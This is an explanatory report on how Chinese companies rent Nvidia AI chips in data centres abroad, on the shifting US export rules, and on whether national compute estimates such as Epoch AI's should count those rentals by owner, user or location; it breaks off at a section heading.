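# Chinese use of foreign cloud computing and how national compute comparisons should count it

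## AI chips, cloud rental and national compute figures

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies run their models on specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most capable ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of those chips to China. Chinese companies have kept access to many of them by renting time on chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. They send their data and programs to the data centre over a network and receive the results the same way. Computing capacity for training and running AI models is called compute.

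Analysts and officials who compare China's compute with that of the United States have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents belongs in the Chinese total. The decision can change the result substantially. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, more than a third of the Chinese total is remote access, which means using chips over a network without owning or holding them. Remote access also has the widest margin of error of any component in absolute terms.

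### What AI chips do

An AI model is a large set of stored numbers, called parameters. Using the model consists mostly of multiplying those numbers by others, and an AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common AI chips. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Huawei sells the Ascend series in China. Operators install the chips in servers and connect the servers with fast networks so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

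To train a model, a developer passes huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusts its parameters after each step. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A chatbot produces its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor, therefore often limits speed, and spare arithmetic capacity helps little.

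### Who is who in a rental

Renting is the normal way to get compute, in America as elsewhere. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use from cloud companies.

The chip owner is the company that bought the servers. Some owners are hyperscalers, the few largest data-centre owners, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Others are neoclouds, smaller and newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest of these.

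A data-centre landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and need not own any chips. DayOne, for instance, runs data centres in Singapore, neighbouring Johor in Malaysia, and several other Asian markets. It began as the international arm of the Chinese developer GDS, which still holds 25%. Data-centre executives told Asia Times that a Chinese company that wants capacity in such a place can either buy computing power or install its own server cabinets. The choice matters a great deal in law and in statistics, because the company has to acquire chips for its own cabinets but acquires only the use of chips when it buys computing power.

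The user is the company whose models run on the chips. It may rent capacity through a reseller, which rents that capacity itself and then rents it out to its own customers. The user may then never deal with the owner, and the owner may not know who the user is. Microsoft resells some neocloud capacity this way, so the practice is not in itself a sign of concealment.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count of units means little. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022:

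H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that is adequate for much AI work. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead.

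The table gives the rate for several chips that matter to the Chinese total. The B200 rate comes from a ChinaTalk article. The other rates are the article's H100e totals divided by its unit counts, most of which are based on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| H800 (made for China) | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| A100 and A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
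| H20 (made for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |

The last row shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it ignores memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under an American limit on arithmetic performance but gave it unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, which convert to only 223,658 H100e. It nevertheless describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference, where memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. The measure overstates the H800, which counts as a full H100 although Nvidia slowed its links to other chips, a handicap in large training runs. Every conversion rate relies on the chip designer's stated peak performance, which few outsiders have been able to check for Huawei's chips.

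These errors affect owned and rented chips differently. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the H20 accounts for nearly half of the foreign compute that China bought legally, while the large overseas sites that Chinese firms rent contain leading-edge Nvidia hardware. A comparison in H100e therefore understates the capacity of the chips inside China to serve users, relative to that of the rented chips.

### American rules on selling chips to China

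The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The restrictions required exporters to get a licence to send certain high-performance chips to China. BIS justified them by citing China's use of such chips for advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The chip controls took effect on 21 October and covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. They applied only to chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800.

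BIS closed that route a year later. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, dated 17 October 2023, it dropped the link-speed test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to buyers anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

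Nvidia responded with the H20, which sold well until the government intervened again. On 9 April 2025, officials told the company that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. The following month, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In late July, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025).

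On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff recounts in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). BIS put this into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but would now decide case by case for the H200 and weaker chips. Among other conditions, the rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States. Eligible chips must also fall below limits on both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, which suggests that BIS had learned from the H20 that limiting arithmetic alone was not enough. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese-headquartered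 buyers outside China.

After that, the main obstacle was Beijing. Chinese authorities asked technology companies to consider domestic chips first, and H200 deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 even as Washington licensed more buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, China began to admit limited numbers under its own import licences, but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval for entry, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company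 had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters. BIS declined to enforce the rule, and some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS said that it had not, and that selling an advanced chip to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company still required a licence. BIS added that bona fide data-centre operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using chips they already had.

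### Why renting was not exporting

However, that Malaysian subsidiary could rent the same chip from a Malaysian owner without a licence. This is because export law traditionally regulates the movement of goods, software and technical know-how, and a rented chip stays where it is.

In reply to an inquiry about cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service falls outside the export regulations. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be exporting those, and an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS kept to this position in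 later opinions, the third of which DeButts (2014) summarised, and cloud companies built their compliance systems on it. In January 2026 the trade lawyer Wise (2026) wrote that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports.

The 2009 inquiry concerned shared systems for storing data and running customers' programs, years before anyone rented thousands of AI chips to train a single model. BIS had noticed the difference by October 2023, when it asked for public comment on the risks of cloud rental, but it did not change the rule. In August 2026, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* still described it as perfectly legal for a Chinese company to rent Nvidia's best chips in Thailand or Malaysia.

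For large rentals this changed on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Access through an intermediary also counts (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to around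 750 H100s.

The new requirement does not apply to rentals below that size. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their deadline is mid-February 2027. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently on the premise that it lacked that power.

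### What national figures are for

Much of the interest in national compute totals comes from the export controls. ChinaTalk's author argues that without a credible number, nobody can tell how well the controls work or how far ahead the United States is. The controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can build. They do not achieve this if developers rent abroad what they cannot buy, and a total that excludes rentals will not show the problem.

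Forecasters also use these figures because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. A country's stock of compute gives some indication of how strong its models may become and how many people it can serve with them. Forecasters therefore want to know how much compute the country's developers can use, whoever owns the hardware.

Beijing discourages imports of the H200 because it wants to rely less on American technology, but a rented chip leaves a Chinese company more exposed than an imported one, since the owner can end the contract or a government can forbid the rental. An assessment of dependence would therefore need to count rented and owned chips separately, even if both do the same work today.

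The Next Web, drawing on documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm. The arrangement goes through a Singapore shell company whose Cayman Islands parent is ultimately owned by Alibaba. Analysts would assign these chips to Malaysia if they count by location, to China if they count by user, and to Singapore if they count by owner, assuming Megaspeed owns the chips.

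American law now uses all of these tests. The 2022 controls depended on a chip's destination, the 2023 controls added the buyer's nationality, and the November 2026 rule added the remote user's nationality. BIS can combine the tests because the same chip may require a licence on several grounds. Compilers of national totals, however, can count each chip in only one country if their figures are to add up to the world's stock.

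## How Chinese companies rent computing power abroad

Most public information about these rentals comes from a few newspaper investigations, chiefly by the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, that relied heavily on anonymous sources. People familiar with the practice said in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, that a Chinese company usually leases a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and that offshore training had grown steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Neither company responded to the newspaper. By contrast, DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had built up a large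 cluster of Nvidia chips before the controls took effect and trained its models in China.

The arrangements differ mainly in how many companies stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user. An American cloud company may be the only one, while the most layered case journalists have described involves a landlord and at least three other intermediaries.

### Renting from American cloud companies

The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. Google or Microsoft owns the chips and the Chinese customer pays it directly, so no intermediary is needed. Many smaller American, European and Asian cloud companies offered the same service. The article is good evidence that Chinese companies could rent servers this way, but it does not show that many did.

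A Chinese company could also rent chips inside the United States. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) thinks this is probably happening but finds much less information about it than about rentals in Southeast Asia. He guesses that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence on its own soil.

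The American rule of November 2026 does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips located in the United States. It restricts exports to foreign countries and transfers within them, and a chip in an American data centre has never been exported, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out. A Chinese company that loses its access in Malaysia could therefore, in principle, rent the same chips in Texas.

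### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

The most fully described rental from a third-country operator is that of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced it in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the investigation. The chips belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, the GB200 and the B300, and that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The deal went as follows:

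1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a company in California that builds servers around them.
2. Aivres found a customer for the computing power before it had a buyer for the servers. This was INF Tech, whose founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly attended the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract.
3. With that contract in place, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, which makes 2,304 in all, or roughly 5,800 H100e at the B200's rate.
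4. The racks were in place at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025, and INF Tech uses them from China over a network.

Indosat therefore owns the chips, and INF Tech pays to use them. Nobody in the chain sold a chip to a Chinese company. None of Indosat, INF Tech or Fudan was on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was entirely legal. PC Gamer, summarising the same investigation, wrote that the chips "made their way to China", which is misleading because they are in Jakarta.

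INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers are subject to the same Indonesian regulations, and added, "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." Nvidia said its compliance staff had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received any chips. None of the three denied the deal in the replies that Tom's Hardware relays, so the outline of the case is fairly solid. The account of who found whom, however, depends on unnamed sources.

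Aivres's role is contentious because of its reported ownership. According to PC Gamer, a third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Tom's Hardware is more cautious, noting that Aivres does not publish its ownership structure. As an American company, Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips without an export licence, as long as it followed the export rules when it resold them.

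The cluster is small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Tan considers it large enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing advanced model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. It is still well above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The National Law Review calculates that five racks of this type exceed the threshold, and Indosat has 32, so it will need a licence to keep serving INF Tech after mid-February 2027.

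### Capacity for the largest tenants

ByteDance and Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, rent on a much larger scale. Some providers buy chips or build whole sites to rent to one such company.

The simplest of these arrangements involve a single American provider. Oracle is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Southeast Asia and has many data centres in Malaysia, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма под натиск*, a Bulgarian summary of Financial Times reporting. The summary does not give the number of chips. Oracle is also connected to ByteDance through TikTok, having stored the data of the app's American users and later joined the consortium that acquired its US business.

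Tencent's agreement with Oracle would have been the largest of all. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed a five-year lease, worth an estimated $7 billion, on about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. On 4 November it reported that Oracle had cancelled the deal. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*, two people told the Financial Times that American officials had raised concerns with Oracle. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had meanwhile urged the company to support Chinese chipmakers. According to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), the agency could not immediately verify the story, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions.

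The reported terms are also hard to reconcile with market prices. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A customer that commits for five years can expect a large discount, and the press accounts do not name the chip model, so the reported figures may be right, but they are best treated as rough. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, from later in November, still lists the lease as a current deal, so a tally of press reports could easily credit Tencent with 100,000 chips it never received.

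ByteDance's planned arrangement with Aolani Cloud has the same structure as INF Tech's but is about sixteen times as large. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the two companies were working to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing a total of roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani would buy the servers, again from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). At the B200's conversion rate, the chips would equal 90,000 H100e. The Reuters subheading describes ByteDance acquiring 36,000 B300s, a different chip, but the article itself describes B200s that Aolani would own. The article cites people familiar with the matter and presents the project as a plan that might not go through.

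ByteDance is a key customer of Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company with priority access to Nvidia's supply, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. Nvidia defended such business in a statement to him, saying that the export rules, by design, "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" and that America must not lose the rest of Asia's market after losing China's.

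Some of this capacity is in Europe. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British neocloud, by renting 2,304 B200s in Norway. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its stock-market listing filing. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale had agreed to supply Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts of capacity, worth about $3 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, Tencent is to get around 6,000 GB300 chips at a site in Indonesia that should be ready in early 2027, and ByteDance also uses an Nscale data centre in Iceland. The Financial Times saw internal documents and spoke to insiders, which makes its report stronger than most, but Reuters could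 not immediately confirm it (*Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*).

### Tencent and Datasection

The case with the most intermediaries involves Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that until recently sold data analysis and marketing services. Much of the chain is on record because Datasection has to inform its shareholders. In July 2025, Datasection (2025) announced that it had procured 5,000 B200 chips for a new site in Osaka at the request of a potential client, which it described only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Six days later, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) reported the order, which had come through a business partner, NowNaw Japan. A second agreement followed in October, which Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) says the company entered into "indirectly", again through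 NowNaw. Datasection also ordered 10,000 B300 chips from the Taiwanese server maker Inventec for a site in Sydney, again to serve one of the largest cloud providers (Lee and Chen, *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*).

The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent. In the passage that Wccftech quotes, the newspaper reported that Datasection's contracts with the customer were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that the two were connected through a third party. Later summaries are often less careful. Tan, for example, writes that Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, but Datasection says that only a third of the chips are B200s and that its contracts run through NowNaw.

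The identification of Tencent as Datasection's customer is the least well-supported part of this account. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter. Barron's cited a person who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Asked about it, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," as Asianet Newsable reports. Datasection was still withholding the customer's name in its August 2026 *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter*.

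NowNaw accounted for 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). For the Sydney site, Inventec builds the servers with Nvidia chips. Datasection owns the servers and houses them in a building owned by DigiCo, a property trust. CUDO Ventures, a London company, helps operate the software that manages the chips. NowNaw is the intermediary between Datasection and the customer. If the customer is Tencent, it may in turn supply the computing power to other companies, since it sells cloud services.

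A user-based count would assign all the capacity in the table below to China. An owner-based count would assign it to the countries in the third column if each operator owns the chips it rents out. Indosat and Datasection clearly do, and the rest probably do. A location-based count would use the fourth column.

| User and provider | Chips reported | Owner's country | Where the chips stand | Latest reported status |
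|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indosat | 2,304 GB200 | Indonesia | Indonesia | In place since October 2025 |
| ByteDance, Oracle | No figure | United States | Southeast Asia | Current in November 2026 |
| ByteDance, Aolani | About 36,000 B200 | Malaysia | Malaysia | Planned in March 2026 |
| ByteDance, Nscale | 2,304 B200 (Norway only) | United Kingdom | Norway and Iceland | In use |
| Tencent, Nscale | About 6,000 GB300 | United Kingdom | Indonesia | Due in early 2027 |
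| Tencent (unconfirmed), Datasection | Part of 5,000 B200 and 10,000 B300 | Japan | Japan and Australia | First revenue in September 2025; Sydney due to open from July 2026 |
| Tencent, Oracle | About 100,000, model not named | United States | Southeast Asia | Reportedly cancelled |

The cancelled Oracle lease accounts for about 100,000 of the roughly 160,000 chips. Another 42,000 are from the Aolani and Indonesian Nscale projects, which were still plans when the newspapers described them. The cases show convincingly that large Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, but adding them up would be a poor way to estimate how much they rent in total.

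### State-linked bodies

Government-linked Chinese organisations, as well as commercial companies, have tried to use foreign clouds. Tan writes, repeating a finding from Reuters, that at least eleven such organisations sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. He does not name them or say how much computing power they wanted. The finding is evidence of demand, but it does not show that they obtained access, so it cannot be added to a count of chips.

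The distinction between private companies and state bodies matters more for the argument over export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of the INF Tech deal see little difference between the two, because Beijing can compel either to cooperate. On that view, a start-up's promise to avoid military work offers limited reassurance. The export rules distinguish between them to some extent, since the Entity List names particular organisations, but the headquarters tests of 2023 and November 2026 do not.

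### Why each company takes part

Chinese developers rent mainly because they cannot get enough good chips at home. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, puts China's total supply of domestic AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million. Many developers also prefer Nvidia's chips for training because they have written much of their code for its software. A data centre in Malaysia or Norway also lets them serve customers outside China. But Chinese law does not let them take private data out of the country, so they have to train models on a Chinese client's own records inside China, according to industry insiders in The Irish Times.

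A large Chinese tenant can greatly increase an operator's revenue. Datasection's grew more than tenfold in a year. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's coming capacity in contracts of five to seven years, and 24 Chasa reports that strong demand in the region has brought higher prices, longer terms and larger advance payments. Some of the extra money compensates neoclouds and their lenders for the risk that Washington may forbid the rentals. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. After the November rule, operators in Asia that had counted on Chinese tenants tried to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, whose company compiles the price index in The Business Times.

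Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, no matter who rents it, and argues that wide access ties foreign developers to American technology. It has nevertheless begun to limit rentals to Chinese companies, reportedly by telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The US government tolerated the rentals for years. Tan infers from its failure to act that this may have been deliberate, because the rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing and gave them a threat they could use later.

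### What the intermediary contributes

The owner's first contribution is capital. Indosat paid about $100 million for its racks, and Aolani's would cost about $2.5 billion. The owner has to raise this money at the start, while the user can spread its payments over the lease. Indosat did not buy until it had a tenant, which suggests that a signed lease makes such a purchase safe enough to finance. In May 2026, Datasection was negotiating with an investment firm for between $500 million and $1 billion to pay for its chips, with no guarantee of getting it.

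The intermediary could also buy chips without an American licence. INF Tech would have needed one to buy the same racks, even for a site in Jakarta, but Indosat did not. The November rule has reduced this advantage. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Indosat placed the same order today, it would need a licence even for an Indonesian tenant. Oracle could still bring chips into Malaysia without one, as long as its Chinese customers stayed under the threshold for remote access.

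Local companies have buildings, power connections and relationships with local authorities that a start-up in Shanghai would take a long time to build up. Indosat already had a site in Jakarta. Datasection, which was new to the business, found space in an existing building in Sydney, but late equipment still caused delays.

Finally, an intermediary makes it harder for others to identify the user. Datasection's accounts name NowNaw as the major customer, but when asked who is behind NowNaw, Datasection cites a duty of confidentiality, which is common in ordinary contracts. The November rule makes it harder to keep the user's identity from the regulator, though not from the public. Chip sellers must now obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller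 knew of a restricted use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before going ahead.

### Rental, smuggling and alleged breaches

Unlike renting, smuggling involves shipping the chips themselves into China, through a third country and without the required licence. Trade lawyers call this diversion. In October 2026, a smuggled B300 rack reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 for a rack sold elsewhere.

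The two are confused partly because the same companies can be suspected of both. US authorities have examined whether Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm with the reported Alibaba connection, helped Chinese customers obtain controlled chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China and says it has cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). In the same article, Tencent says its leasing complies with export controls and that it knows of no unlawful activity. Federal authorities have reportedly also investigated Aivres, which supplied the servers for INF Tech and was to supply them for ByteDance. This comes from OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage that does not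 represent the organisation's official view, so it is weak evidence by itself. Investigating a supplier would not make a customer's rental unlawful anyway.

BIS has, however, made the legal status of past rentals less certain. Tan called the arrangements "perfectly legal" in May 2026, and lawyers had said the same of INF Tech six months earlier, but they were describing the law as BIS then enforced it. In November BIS took the position that part of this business had been illegal since 2023. The 2023 controls restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to include chips that go to a foreign data centre whose main user is such a company, using a 50 percent test. An article in the National Law Review is openly sceptical of this reading, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services.

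If the interpretation stands, it will matter most for sites that depend on one Chinese tenant. INF Tech's racks might be one example, and Datasection's Osaka cluster another if Tencent is the customer. A small customer of a large American cloud company would be little affected. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rules before deciding how much of their 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to move to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, an early December 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

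## The case for counting chips by owner and leaving rentals out

Under an owner-based count, the chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle count as American and those that INF Tech uses in Jakarta count as Indonesian. The main such count is Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners data, which is meant to show which companies control the world's AI compute. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI judges ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. When an AI developer uses chips through a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company, so its figures for Chinese companies leave out the chips they rent abroad.

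Erich Grunewald also counted chips by owner when he forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. He excluded remote access because the Chinese company never owns the chips, but he included smuggled chips, regardless of whether the purchase was legal. He discussed rentals separately, including a large cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI works mainly from the sellers' financial accounts. Its *Methodology* describes two steps: estimating how many chips of each type a designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then dividing them among the buyers. The second step is easy for the chips that Google and Amazon design, since each company kept its own through 2025. It is harder for Nvidia's, because Nvidia has many more customers and often sells to them through server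 makers.

Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then checks the result against their reported spending on equipment and buildings. For example, analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was a little over 21% (19 ÷ 0.88).

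Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than smaller buyers, so they get more chips for their money than their share of revenue suggests. Epoch AI corrects for this with a simple ratio:

hyperscaler's chips per dollar ÷ average buyer's chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. If they make up half the market and pay 5% to 10% less, they get about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

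For China, Epoch AI adds up all of Huawei's Ascend chips, the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, and an estimated 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before the 2022 controls. Nvidia's separate chips for China make this easier, because the buyers of H20s are almost always in China. The exceptions are small, such as the sale of about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the last quarter in which Nvidia sold the chip. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, so Epoch AI will have to rely more on Nvidia's disclosures about its sales to China to count Chinese purchases of that chip.

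The Chinese estimate could be too high or too low. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells every chip it makes, which it admits may be wrong. But it counts only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it misses those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

### China's share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (6 April 2026) put the Chinese share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The five largest American hyperscalers owned more than 70%. Epoch AI does not publish an American total, but its estimates for those five plus CoreWeave and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, add up to nearly 80%.

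Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e, up from roughly 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to a press report quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Their stock grew almost fivefold in two years, but their share of the world total fell. About 400,000 H100e came from Nvidia's official sales and most of the rest from Huawei, so the total depends heavily on Huawei's stated chip performance.

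This still seems to be Epoch AI's latest estimate of China's share by owner. In late November 2026, its *AI chips* listed newer data on chip sales and imports but no newer ownership figures. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10%, but it covers where chips have ended up since 2022 and is based largely on customs records, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not evidence of growth.

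The 5% also excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated separately three weeks later in *Diversion and resale* (2026). One method added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e, then scaled the total up for undetected smuggling and down for allegations that might be false. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100e. The other method multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

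The ownership chart leaves out smuggled chips by default, but readers can switch them on as a separate Chinese category. Including them would raise China's share to roughly 8% or 9%. The world total would stay the same because it already includes these chips as Nvidia sales.

### Tracing chips through sales

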